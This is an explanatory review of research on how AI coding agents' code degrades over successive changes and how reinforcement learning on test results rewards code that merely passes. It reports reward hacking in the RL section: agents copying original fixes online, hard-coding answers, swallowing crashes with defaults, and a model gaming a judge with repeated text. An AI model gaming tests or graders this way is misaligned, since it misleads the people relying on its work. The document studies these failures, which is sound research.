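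AI progress seems to be fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that this might not apply to work that is harder to verify. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, when progress was easy to verify, agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker on problems that required strategic judgement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

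Model capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR, November 2026). But models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

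Practice at building whole projects helps agents build them. *From Repositories to Training Environments* turned open-source projects into exercises where an agent rebuilds the project from a description. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to imitate a stronger model's more successful attempts. Its score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 23.8% to 46.4%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 45.1%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 65.8% to 72.2%. The researchers selected the attempts by their test results, so the trained model may have learned to finish large projects without learning to organise them well.

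None of this work measured whether code was easy to maintain, and designing a program is quite different from judging a philosophical argument. Ease of checking may also be too simple an explanation for what agents do well. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* analysed agent transcripts to find out why agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and found little or no support for any of the hypotheses tested. The paper attributes this mostly to its method and data, but also reports increased doubt that simple, measurable properties of a task can explain the pattern.

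## How code worsens as an agent keeps extending it

People rarely stop at the first version of a program. The charity that wanted letters for unpaid pledges may later ask an agent to add a monthly summary, and then support for a fourth spreadsheet. In studies where agents make a series of such changes, the code usually becomes more complex and repetitive, and features that used to work often break. The most direct evidence on code structure comes from SlopCodeBench, where agents design a program from scratch and then have to extend their own design. Benchmarks that start from existing open-source projects mostly count broken tests, which can accumulate even in tidy code.

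### How SlopCodeBench works

The 36 problems have three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in total. An agent starts the first checkpoint with a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and starts a new session in the folder containing its program. The agent has up to two hours and can try the examples in the specification, but it doesn't see the results of the hidden tests. The researchers then run those tests and measure the code. Any faults carry over to the next checkpoint.

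Some benchmarks replace the agent's work with a correct solution after each step. Orlanski and colleagues avoided this because a poor early decision would then have no later consequences.

In the main experiments, agents received a prompt to solve the specification completely, which added, "That is all you need to do." The prompt didn't mention tidy code or later specifications, so the results show what agents do by default. Instructions to write better code made the programs less complex and repetitive, but mostly didn't stop them from getting worse.

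### How early choices affect later checkpoints

At the first checkpoint of the code-search problem, the tool reads a file of rules. Each rule contains either exact text or a regular expression, so a short function can do the searching:

```python
# constructed example
def find_matches(text, rule):
    pattern = rule["pattern"]
    if rule["kind"] == "exact":
        pattern = re.escape(pattern)
    for found in re.finditer(pattern, text):
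        yield found.start(), found.end()
```

This function treats a Python file as one long string of characters. It still works at the second checkpoint, which adds JavaScript and C++, because searching text is the same in every language.

The third checkpoint introduces patterns such as `$X == $X`, where `$X` stands for any single piece of code and both copies must match the same text. This pattern should find `total(a, b) == total(a, b)`, which compares something with itself and is probably a mistake. A regular expression can handle simple names, but it can't reliably tell where a piece of code with nested brackets ends. So the tool needs a parser for each language to turn the code into a tree, but `find_matches` only works on text.

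The agent could reorganise the program to give each kind of rule its own search function and each language its own component. It could instead add a branch to `find_matches` for the tree search. The branch is quicker to write, and the tests accept either version. But the last two checkpoints add more detailed rules and three more languages. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues show, a single function had reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. It contained nearly all the program's decisions, with one loop holding branches for every kind of rule and every way of finding a match.

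A good programmer might also have started with the short function, since writing parsers that nobody has asked for wastes effort. The first specification does contain a hint that other languages might follow, because each rule can list the languages it applies to, even though "python" is the only value allowed. By the third checkpoint, the agent doesn't need foresight to see that searching text is no longer enough, and it can reorganise the program then.

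### Measuring erosion and verbosity

To calculate erosion, Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity and its length:

```text
mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10
          ------------------------------------------
                    mass of all functions
```

Because of the square root, a function's length affects its mass less than its complexity does. If a function becomes four times as long without any new branches, its mass only doubles.

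Suppose a search tool has these three functions:

| Function (constructed example) | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| `find_matches` | 8 | 36 | 8 × 6 = 48 |
| `print_matches` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

None of them has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. An agent then adds a feature by patching `find_matches`, which grows to 64 lines with a complexity of 14. Its mass is now 14 × 8 = 112, and the total is 30 + 112 + 16 = 158. Erosion is 112/158, or 0.71.

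If the agent had put the same six extra decisions in a new function of 25 lines, that function would have a complexity of 7 and a mass of 35. No function would be above the cutoff, and erosion would still be 0.

The cutoff can make the score jump in a small program. If `find_matches` had 49 lines and a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0. Adding one `if` would raise erosion to about 0.63 but make the code hardly any harder to read. Averages over many programs are therefore more informative than a single program's score.

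Verbosity is simpler:

```text
verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern
            -----------------------------------------------------
                              all lines of code
```

A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once toward verbosity. If a 200-line program has 40 wasteful lines and 30 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30.

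The two scores don't cover everything that makes code hard to maintain. For example, a program that is confusingly divided into files could score 0 on both. The project's website, *slop code bench*, uses "slop" to mean surface-level verbosity and structural patterns, without implying a judgement of overall quality.

### Results for 15 models

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. No model fully solved any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same problems, lists it at 14.29%, one checkpoint fewer.

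These rates are low partly because the researchers dropped problems that strong agents could solve in one attempt, and partly because tests from earlier checkpoints continue to count. If an agent mishandles an error message at the second checkpoint and never repairs it, it can't fully pass any later checkpoint that still requires the message. Such a failure, already present in the code when the next task starts, is called an inherited test failure. GPT-5.5's rate rises to 28.1% without the tests from earlier checkpoints. It passed every test of behaviour that the specification explicitly describes at 66.8% of checkpoints, and Opus 4.6 did so at 67.3%.

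Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. A growing program would probably gain some complex functions even if it were written carefully, so the rise in erosion is better evidence than this count that the code got worse. The average complexity of each program's most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0, which suggests that agents kept adding branches to functions that were already too big.

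Copying seems to explain most of the rise in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of other wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. Those other patterns can still make up most of the verbosity score. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, 24.9% of GPT-5.5's lines match a wasteful pattern, while only 4.7% are duplicates.

Erosion averaged 0.68 over all checkpoints but grew by an average of 0.0264 per checkpoint, which would add about 0.12 over a problem of typical length. The agents' first versions must therefore already have had a lot of their complexity in a few large functions, so improving those versions might help as much as slowing the later decline.

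The average cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2 times from start to finish, even though agents were changing a smaller share of the program. Messy code may be one reason, but a larger program also takes longer to read, and later specifications may be harder. The rise in cost alone therefore doesn't show that messy code slows agents down.

### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects to find out whether ordinary software worsens in the same way. They took up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history, 13,667 in all.

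| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The averages for human projects come from their latest versions. A step is one checkpoint for agents and the gap between two sampled commits for human projects.

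Human code also tends to get more verbose, almost as often as agents' code does. The two differ more in how high both scores are and how fast they grow. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the agents' average.

The comparison is imperfect because the agents wrote small, new programs, while many of the human projects are mature and some contain millions of lines. One large function can dominate the erosion score of a small program but barely affect that of a project with thousands of functions. Popularity made little difference to the score, which averaged 0.33 for projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 for those with at least 10,000. But stars are a poor guide to how large a project is, so these averages don't rule out an effect of size.

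The steps also differ in size. Each checkpoint adds a substantial feature, whereas a commit may only fix a typo. But if the researchers sampled 30 commits from a project with thousands, each step could cover months of work. It is hard to say which side this difference favours.

The verbosity score may also be biased against agents. The researchers based some of their rules for wasteful code on examples from agents' code, so the rules could miss wasteful habits that are more common among people. The erosion score doesn't have this problem, and agents still scored twice as high as people on it.

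Some recent commits to the human projects probably involved AI too, but this seems to have had little effect on the comparison. In 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, verbosity typically changed by only 0.002 and erosion by only 0.014.

The comparison used only Python code, although the problems can be solved in any language. A fairer test would ask experienced programmers to work through the same 36 problems, also without knowing what comes next. Until then, the doubled scores are good evidence that agents' programs differ from typical Python projects, but weaker evidence that people would have done better on these tasks.

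### Broken features in existing projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents working on their own code with agents doing the same tasks on clean code, which SlopCodeBench doesn't do. The benchmark, originally called *EvoClaw*, contains 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. Each milestone is a group of changes with a common purpose.

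In one setup, an agent starts with an old version of a project and receives each milestone after completing the milestones that one depends on. The agent's earlier changes stay in the code. In a second setup, the agent gets each milestone separately and starts from the human developers' code. Both setups use the same milestones, so the milestones' size and difficulty can't explain the difference in results.

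The score for a milestone combines two measures:

```text
recall    = required tests fixed / all required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a milestone requires the agent to make 20 failing tests pass. The agent fixes 15 but breaks 45 tests of older features. Recall is 0.75, precision is 0.26 (16/61), and the score is 0.39. Since the average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones, one mistake in widely used code can easily outweigh a successful new feature.

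The leading models scored over 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness. The gap was even larger on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work. No agent passed all the tests for more than 13.37% of milestones in continuous work, and most of the milestones that agents did pass came early.

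Agents could still add new features, and recall kept rising at a fairly steady rate, but precision levelled off as broken tests built up. Deng and colleagues tracked each test that Opus 4.6 broke in Claude Code until the agent repaired it or the work ended. In later milestones, a growing share of failures were inherited from earlier ones or came from tests that could no longer run.

The number of turns agents needed followed a similar pattern. In the middle of a series, they needed fewer than when they worked on the same milestones separately, probably because they already knew the project. Towards the end they needed more, as they spent time on accumulated errors.

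This is strong evidence that agents are less successful when they work on their own earlier code. It is weaker evidence about maintainability, because the benchmark counts faults and doesn't measure structure. A simple mistake in a well-designed program could break a test and lower the agent's score at one milestone after another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers used to classify the causes, attributed about 57% of the recorded failures to logic errors. Poor structure may have made some of those errors more likely, but the study can't show how many.

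### Confusion between tasks

Agents can also do worse on a series of tasks because they mix them up. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-STEPS, a benchmark built from 963 pull requests to six Python projects, arranged in 168 chains of 3 to 11. The main comparison used 15 chains containing 80 pull requests. Agents received the requests separately on clean code, one after another while building on their own code, or all at once in a single document.

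| Model | Separately | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.25% | 43.75% | 45.00% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.25% | 48.75% | 37.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.75% | 43.75% | 38.75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.25% | 31.25% | 27.50% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.75% | 32.50% | 37.50% |

Every model completed fewer requests when it worked on them one after another. The drop ranged from 7.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Chat to 22.5 for Sonnet 4.5. Part of the drop may come from stricter grading, since tests from earlier requests still applied.

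Unlike SlopCodeBench, SWE-STEPS keeps the conversation from one request to the next, which seems to have caused many of the failures. In 20 of Sonnet 4.5's 45 failed requests, the agent went back to an earlier task instead of doing the current one. This count is approximate because Gemini 3 Pro sorted the failures into categories. In one example, a request in the data library pandas asked the agent to repair the function `json_normalize`. The agent saw test results from a feature it had worked on two requests earlier, mistook that feature for the current task and implemented it again. A mix-up like this has little to do with how well the agent organised its code.

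Shastry and colleagues also used SonarQube, a static analyser, to compare the agents' code with the original developers' code for the same requests. This is a closer comparison than the one between SlopCodeBench programs and unrelated projects. In the three projects shown, agents tended to add more complexity than the developers did. The developers' changes sometimes reduced complexity, perhaps because the developers also tidied up existing code.

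Passing the tests did not guarantee clean code. On the haystack project, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven requests, but SonarQube's estimate of the technical debt in its code rose sharply near the end, while the estimate for the developers' code stayed close to zero. The smaller set has only two chains from haystack, so this could be an unusual case.

### Large changes in a single step

Agents may do badly on a long series of changes simply because it is a lot of work. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard large changes can be even when agents start from human-written code. In each of its 48 tasks, an agent must take a Python project from one release to the next in a single step, using the release notes and related discussions. The original developers changed an average of 21 files per task.

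GPT-5.2 completed 22.92% of these tasks, compared with 72.80% of SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.7 had the best result, 39.58%, in the SWE-agent harness, but completed only 4.17% in OpenHands. There are only 48 tasks, so each is worth about two percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

The tasks that no agent solved each combined 14.84 pull requests on average, compared with 1.67 in the easiest group. No agent had to build on its own work from an earlier task, so messy code from earlier tasks can't explain these failures. A low score on a long task alone therefore doesn't show that an agent's earlier code held it back. To show that, researchers need to compare the same changes on clean code and on the agent's own code, as SWE-Milestone and SWE-STEPS do. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses whole releases but links them, so that each upgrade starts from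 the code the agent produced for the previous one.

### Repeated rounds towards a fixed target

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure maintainability through tests alone. They argue that if code is easy to change, an agent should keep making progress without breaking older features. The original benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) used a published release with 226 tasks.

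In each task, two agents start with an old version of a project and work toward a newer one, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. The other, the programmer, changes the code to meet them but can't run the tests. The benchmark then runs the tests, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

After each round, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap in passing tests the agents have closed. A value of 1 means that they have closed it completely, and a negative value means that fewer tests pass than at the start. The final score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average:

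```text
EvoScore = (γ × a₁ + γ² × a₂ + γ³ × a₃ + ...) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + ...)

a₁, a₂, a₃ = share of the gap closed after rounds 1, 2, 3
γ          = how much more each round counts than the one before
```

Suppose one pair of agents has closed 0.6 of the gap after each of three rounds, while another has closed 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.9. Both score 0.6 if γ is 1. If γ is 2, later rounds count for more, so the second pair scores 0.73 while the first still scores 0.6.

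A high score doesn't necessarily mean the code is easy to maintain, since a model that is good at repairing faults could score well even with messy code. Progress may also have slowed in later rounds because the hardest requirements were left, rather than because the code got worse, since the target never changes and agents made most of their progress in the first four rounds.

The results on broken tests are clearer. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

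Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful solutions with the developers' code. On Pylint, a static analyser that checks things like naming and line length, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers more often than they scored worse. On the maintainability index, which takes cyclomatic complexity into account, all 20 scored worse more often than better. At a quick glance, such code could therefore look better than it is.

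The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers, which the paper interprets as a failure to invest in better structure. This may be partly because the programmer agent was told to make only necessary changes and not to go beyond the requirements, which would discourage it from reorganising the code. The developers had months to work on the project and were free to make improvements that no test required.

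## Why training on tests favours code that merely works

Reinforcement learning on test results rewards code for passing and ignores its structure. A well-organised solution and a hack earn the same reward if both pass, and if hacks pass slightly more often, training makes them more common. The reward is also given before anyone has tried to change the code, so it doesn't reflect how easy the code is to change. Training on tests therefore probably does little for maintainability. It is less clear how much this training makes code worse, because hacky code can also come from messy human code in the training data, missing context and prompts that don't ask for quality.

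### How reinforcement learning on tests works

Training starts with a model that can already write code and a large set of tasks with hidden tests. For each task, the training system goes through four steps:

1. The model attempts the task several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The system runs the tests on the code from each attempt.
3. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward, a training score that an automatic check computes.
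4. The system adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely.

The last step needs a number for how hard to push each attempt up or down. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, gets that number by comparing each attempt with the others at the same task. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

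```text
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose six of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are:

```text
each pass:      (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58
each failure:   (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73
```

If one of the six passing attempts has a clean design and the other five are hacks, all six get +0.58. Training then reinforces hacks five times and the clean design once, so it may strengthen whatever style the model already uses most when it succeeds.

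When all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the task, even if some solutions are much better organised than others. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes the same effect in attempts that repeat one edit and so share one outcome. When seven pass, the single failure gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest in magnitude in the group, even though that attempt might have had the best design and one small mistake.

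GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same value, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If a passing attempt contains a sound fix, a needless guard and an unused function, training makes all three more likely. Karpathy complained to Patel that this is "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces only one number, and training reinforces even the wrong turns if the final answer is right.

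Much of this noise should cancel out over many attempts. An unused function doesn't affect the test results, so it should appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. But habits that raise the chance of passing don't cancel out. One such habit might be using a try-catch block to replace a crash with a default value. A crash usually fails the test, while the default value may happen to be right or may never be checked.

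### Different designs, same test results

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, give a small example of two designs that earn the same test result. A C++ program uses a function called `add` in many places. Over three steps, an agent has to make it work for whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, and finally for very large whole numbers. These are two of the possible results, slightly reformatted:

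```cpp
// a separate copy for each type
int       add(int a, int b)             { return a + b; }
float     add(float a, float b)         { return a + b; }
double    add(double a, double b)       { return a + b; }
long long add(long long a, long long b) { return a + b; }

// one definition for all types
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

The tests check that the sums are right, so both versions pass all of them. If the program later needs another type of number, a developer has to write a fifth copy in the first version but can leave the second one alone. Of the 23 combinations of model and set-up in the study, 17 produced the copies. (One table in the paper gives 13, but its figures for this kind of failure add up to only half of the paper's total.)

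Four one-line copies are not much of a burden. Some C++ programmers might prefer them, because the template accepts any type that supports addition, including text, and the owner may not want that. Copying is a bigger problem when each copy is 70 lines long, as in the circuit simulator that Opus 4.5 wrote for SlopCodeBench.

The benchmark has 21 such tasks, each in a small C++ project that the researchers wrote for it. Each task targets one of nine aspects of maintainability, such as reusing existing code, keeping responsibilities separate or avoiding unnecessary dependencies. The task is worded like an ordinary feature request and doesn't mention the aspect it targets. Ten tasks involve a single change, and the other eleven have multiple steps, each building on the code from the one before.

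The researchers grade every solution with functional tests, which check what the program does, and structural checks, which look for signs of the shortcut. In one task, a project already has code that reads and validates search filters, and the agent must let users type a filter such as `status=open, priority=3` on one line. A good solution converts the line into the form the existing code accepts. The structural check looks for signs of a second parser, such as new code for reading numbers or repeated error messages outside the validation files.

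Across the 23 combinations and 21 tasks, the 483 attempts ended as follows:

| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests and the structural checks | 36.2% |
| Passed the tests but failed the structural checks | 13.3% |
| Failed only the tests | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 10.4% |
| Didn't compile | 8.7% |

Of the 239 attempts that passed the functional tests, 64 (27%) failed the structural checks. If the tasks had been used for training, with the functional tests as the reward, all 239 attempts would have scored 1.

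In one task, the agent had to write code to pass data between two neighbouring parts of a program. Fifteen of the 23 combinations produced working code in which the function that passed the data also validated or added to it, which was the receiving part's job. A maintainer who later changed the validation rules might check only the receiving part and miss the rules in that function.

The eleven agents passed both kinds of check 45.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the twelve models that answered without an agent's tools. The best agents, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each solved 12 of the 21 tasks. Success fell from 53.5% on single changes to 20.6% on tasks with several steps, but ordinary bugs also lowered the second figure, so the drop can't be attributed to worse structure alone.

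Unlike most coding agents, these could read files but not run code, so they probably failed some functional tests they would otherwise have passed. Each combination tried each task only once. Some structural checks search for specific names or pieces of text, so they may reject an unusual but sensible design. Zhu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by testing the checks on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses. The study graded finished models, so it can't show that training on tests gave them these habits.

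Larger programs give agents other ways to pass tests without a sound design. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that some agents built each feature in isolation, so the features failed to share data.

### Training ends before the next change

A test-based reward usually covers one task, and the episode ends once the agent has made its change and the system has run the tests. Pass-to-pass tests protect existing features, but they don't measure how hard it will be to add the next one.

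A constructed example shows why this matters. Suppose an agent can either write a quick hack or take more care over the design. The hack is slightly more likely to pass today's tests, because the careful version touches more code and has more room for mistakes. Four more changes will follow, and they are harder to make in the hacked code:

| | Chance of passing now | Chance of passing each later change | Expected passes in five tasks |
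|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 + 4 × 0.50 = 2.95 |
| Clean design | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 + 4 × 0.85 = 4.30 |

The hack scores higher than the clean design, 0.95 to 0.90, when the reward covers only the first task, but much lower when it covers all five.

Training on the one-task reward can even make the model less likely to write the clean design. If it writes hacks and clean designs equally often, the average reward is 0.925 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. Over many attempts, the average advantage is then about +0.09 for the hack and −0.09 for the clean design. Each clean solution that passes is still reinforced, but clean solutions fail twice as often as hacks, and the failures outweigh the passes.

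The clean design lowers the chance of passing the first task by 0.05, so over five tasks it comes out ahead if it raises the chance of passing each of the four later changes by more than 0.0125. The gap in the table is much larger, at 0.35 per change, so a single later change is enough to make the clean design the better choice. The hack is better only if most such programs never change again, with an average of fewer than one later change for every seven programs.

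The argument therefore depends on whether hacks make later changes harder, and the evidence is mixed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) includes a case in which a human's code and an agent's code both passed the first task's tests, but the next change succeeded only on the human's version. But *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that agents' code was as good a starting point as developers' code whenever the tests from earlier tasks still passed. If that holds generally, a reward based on later changes would mostly teach agents to stop breaking old features, and would do less to improve the design of their code.

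Rewarding a whole series of changes would also take more compute and give less precise feedback. Each score would require running five tasks, and if the fourth change failed, the score wouldn't show whether a poor decision at the start or a simple mistake near the end caused the failure.

### What developers reward in practice

Most published work on reinforcement learning for code relies on running the code. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers published from 2018 to 2025 and sorted their rewards into five types:

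- execution: whether the code compiles and passes tests;
- similarity: how closely the output matches a reference answer;
- retrieval: how well the model finds or ranks relevant code;
- coverage: how much of a program the generated tests reach;
- preference: how a person or a model judges the output.

Execution is the most common of the five types, though preference is growing fastest. None of them directly measures how easy code is to change. Preference can reflect readability, but the survey recommends that developers treat preference as a secondary signal when they can run tests. Repairing issues in real projects is the task closest to a coding agent's work, and systems for it such as SWE-Gym, DeepSWE and SWE-Swiss centre on tests. SWE-RL instead rewards similarity to a reference, without running the code.

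The survey may understate how common plain test rewards are, because Masud and colleagues left out papers that used a generic success signal without analysing the reward's design. Those papers would often have used a simple pass or fail.

When researchers do combine several rewards, they commonly add them with fixed weights, which can give a broken program a higher score than a working one. Suppose the tests count for 40% of the score and a tidiness rating counts for 60%. A broken but tidy program rated 0.9 gets 0.54, while a working but messy one rated 0.2 gets 0.52, so training would reward the broken program more. Masud and colleagues advise developers to give credit for secondary goals only once the code passes the tests. They found no paper that used a Pareto-aware method, which would look for solutions that can't improve on one goal without getting worse on another.

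Laboratories have practical reasons to rely on tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, compares tests with model judges and expert reviewers. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". Model judges can assess much more of what a user wants, but a model in training learns to exploit their mistakes. Expert reviewers avoid both problems, but they can't grade the huge number of attempts that training requires.

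Karpathy gave Patel an extreme example of how a judge can fail. A model in training began to get perfect scores in mathematics from the model grading it. Its answers started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as completely correct. Developers can teach the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other weaknesses. A judge of code quality could have the same problem, with less obvious symptoms.

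The Qwen team's reward for software tasks is the pass or fail result of a test script run on the final state of the project. The team builds its tasks from real pull requests, much as SWE-bench does, and uses a model to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that don't match the request.

The team found that some attempts passed by cheating, for instance by looking up the original fix online. Across three versions of SWE-bench, 28.57% of attempts passed but triggered a monitor for such behaviour. Training with a penalty for it cut that share to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This is a large reduction in reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. But the monitor checks how the agent got its answer, not how well the code is organised, so it could flag a tidy fix copied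 from the project's developers and accept a messy one the agent wrote itself.

The KwaiKAT team at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, describes a more detailed reward in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The largest part depends on passing every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. Failed attempts can earn partial credit for finding the right files or passing some of the tests. Smaller terms penalise faults such as malformed tool calls and repeated text, and encourage the agent to delete temporary scripts and logs when it finishes.

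The team also trained a model to judge the agent's working methods against a rubric, a list of grading criteria. One criterion penalises long Python programs inside a `python -c` command, a habit much like the pasted shell scripts described earlier. Others check whether the agent reproduced the bug and ran the relevant tests after fixing it.

Most of these terms concern the way the agent works. Code quality matters more when the team selects successful attempts for the model to imitate. The report warns that selecting them by test results alone is misleading, because some attempts pass the tests by hard-coding answers or taking other shortcuts. The team therefore also scores how well an attempt follows the project's conventions and whether it bypasses the project's existing mechanisms. The report doesn't say whether this makes the resulting code easier to maintain.

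Kuaishou's system uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead of GRPO. In PPO, an older method, a second model estimates how well an attempt is going, so training can credit or blame individual steps. This should reduce the noise that Karpathy described. However, more precise credit doesn't add information about code quality, so if the final reward is only a test result, a hack that passes still counts as a success.

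### Length bias as a possible cause of verbose code

Training can also affect how much a model writes. In preference training, a model learns from people's or other models' judgements about which of two answers is better. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites research showing that preference data and the reward models built from it often favour longer answers, and that much of the apparent improvement from preference training came from this extra length. A model that has learned to write longer answers might also write longer programs.

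GRPO has a different bias. Its original version divides the push on each attempt by the attempt's length, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out. With six passes out of eight, the push for every thousand tokens looks like this:

| | 1,000-token attempt | 4,000-token attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| Failure | −1.73 | −0.43 |

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes a length bias in this kind of training. A long failed attempt is penalised less per token than a short one, so failed attempts tend to grow longer. Successful attempts tend to get shorter, because each token in a short one is reinforced more strongly. The bias therefore doesn't easily explain verbose code that passes its tests. It might still contribute if a model that learns to write at length when it is struggling does the same on tasks it eventually solves.

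This length also includes the model's reasoning, which can be much longer than the program it produces. Kadam considers both kinds of length bias plausible causes of verbosity but notes that nobody had directly studied how either one affects code quality. He also found no direct measurement of whether long reasoning leads to long code. Newer methods such as DAPO and Dr. GRPO change how training weights the tokens, partly to remove the bias. Switching from GRPO to PPO isn't enough, because several open-source versions of PPO also divide by length.

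The clearest case of training that made code longer comes from the Qwen team's work on web pages. When model judges scored pages from screenshots, with or without the source code, the models being trained learned to raise their scores by writing more and more CSS and JavaScript. When the team switched to a judge that operated the page in a browser and scored what happened, code length stayed stable and the results improved. This shows that a poorly chosen reward can make code bloated, but the reward here came from model judges rather than tests.

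### Other explanations for messy code

Models learn to write code by imitating people long before they are trained on tests, and a lot of human code is hasty or unfinished. Some of the models' bad habits must come from this imitation or from later training on human preferences, because early models had them too. Kadam cites a study of 4,066 programs that ChatGPT wrote well before today's agents existed. It found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of them.

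In SlopCodeBench, agents' programs scored about twice as high for erosion as human projects did, which suggests that imitation alone doesn't explain agents' code. But the human projects were public and had a history of changes, whereas training data probably also includes homework, abandoned experiments and short tutorial examples. An agent that imitates people could therefore write worse code than a typical open-source project.

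Missing context is another possible cause, especially when a task is unusual. But some of the failures in Needle in the Repo happened even though the project contained the necessary information. The agent could have read the existing filter code, and a careful developer would have looked for it.

Prompts may also be part of the cause, since most benchmarks ask only for working code. If agents could write clean code but weren't asked to, asking for it should solve most of the problem. In SlopCodeBench, such requests improved agents' initial code but mostly didn't stop it from getting worse later. Kadam tested quality instructions on four models and found that, when the model was called only once, the instructions increased maintainability issues for all four. Prompts therefore seem to explain only part of the problem, though training on tests could be one reason models follow these instructions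 poorly.

These causes can work together. Human code provides examples of hacks, a vague prompt leaves room for them, and a test-based reward doesn't penalise hacks that pass the tests. The way this reward works is a strong reason to think test-based training fails to remove bad habits, but showing that it creates or worsens them requires evidence from models at different stages of training.

Researchers could get that evidence by saving copies of a model before, during and after reinforcement learning on tests. They would give each copy the same tasks with the same prompt, then compare the structure of the passing solutions. The comparison should include only tasks that every copy can solve, because later copies would also pass harder tasks, which need longer and more complicated programs. If the code gets messier during training, the reward is probably responsible, but if it is equally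 messy from the start, imitation is the more likely cause.

Researchers could test whether agents write hacky code because training ignores later changes to that code. They could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, rewarding one for each separate task and the other for a whole series of changes. To test whether agents pick up the habit by imitating human code, they could vary the quality of the human code the model learns from and keep the later training the same.

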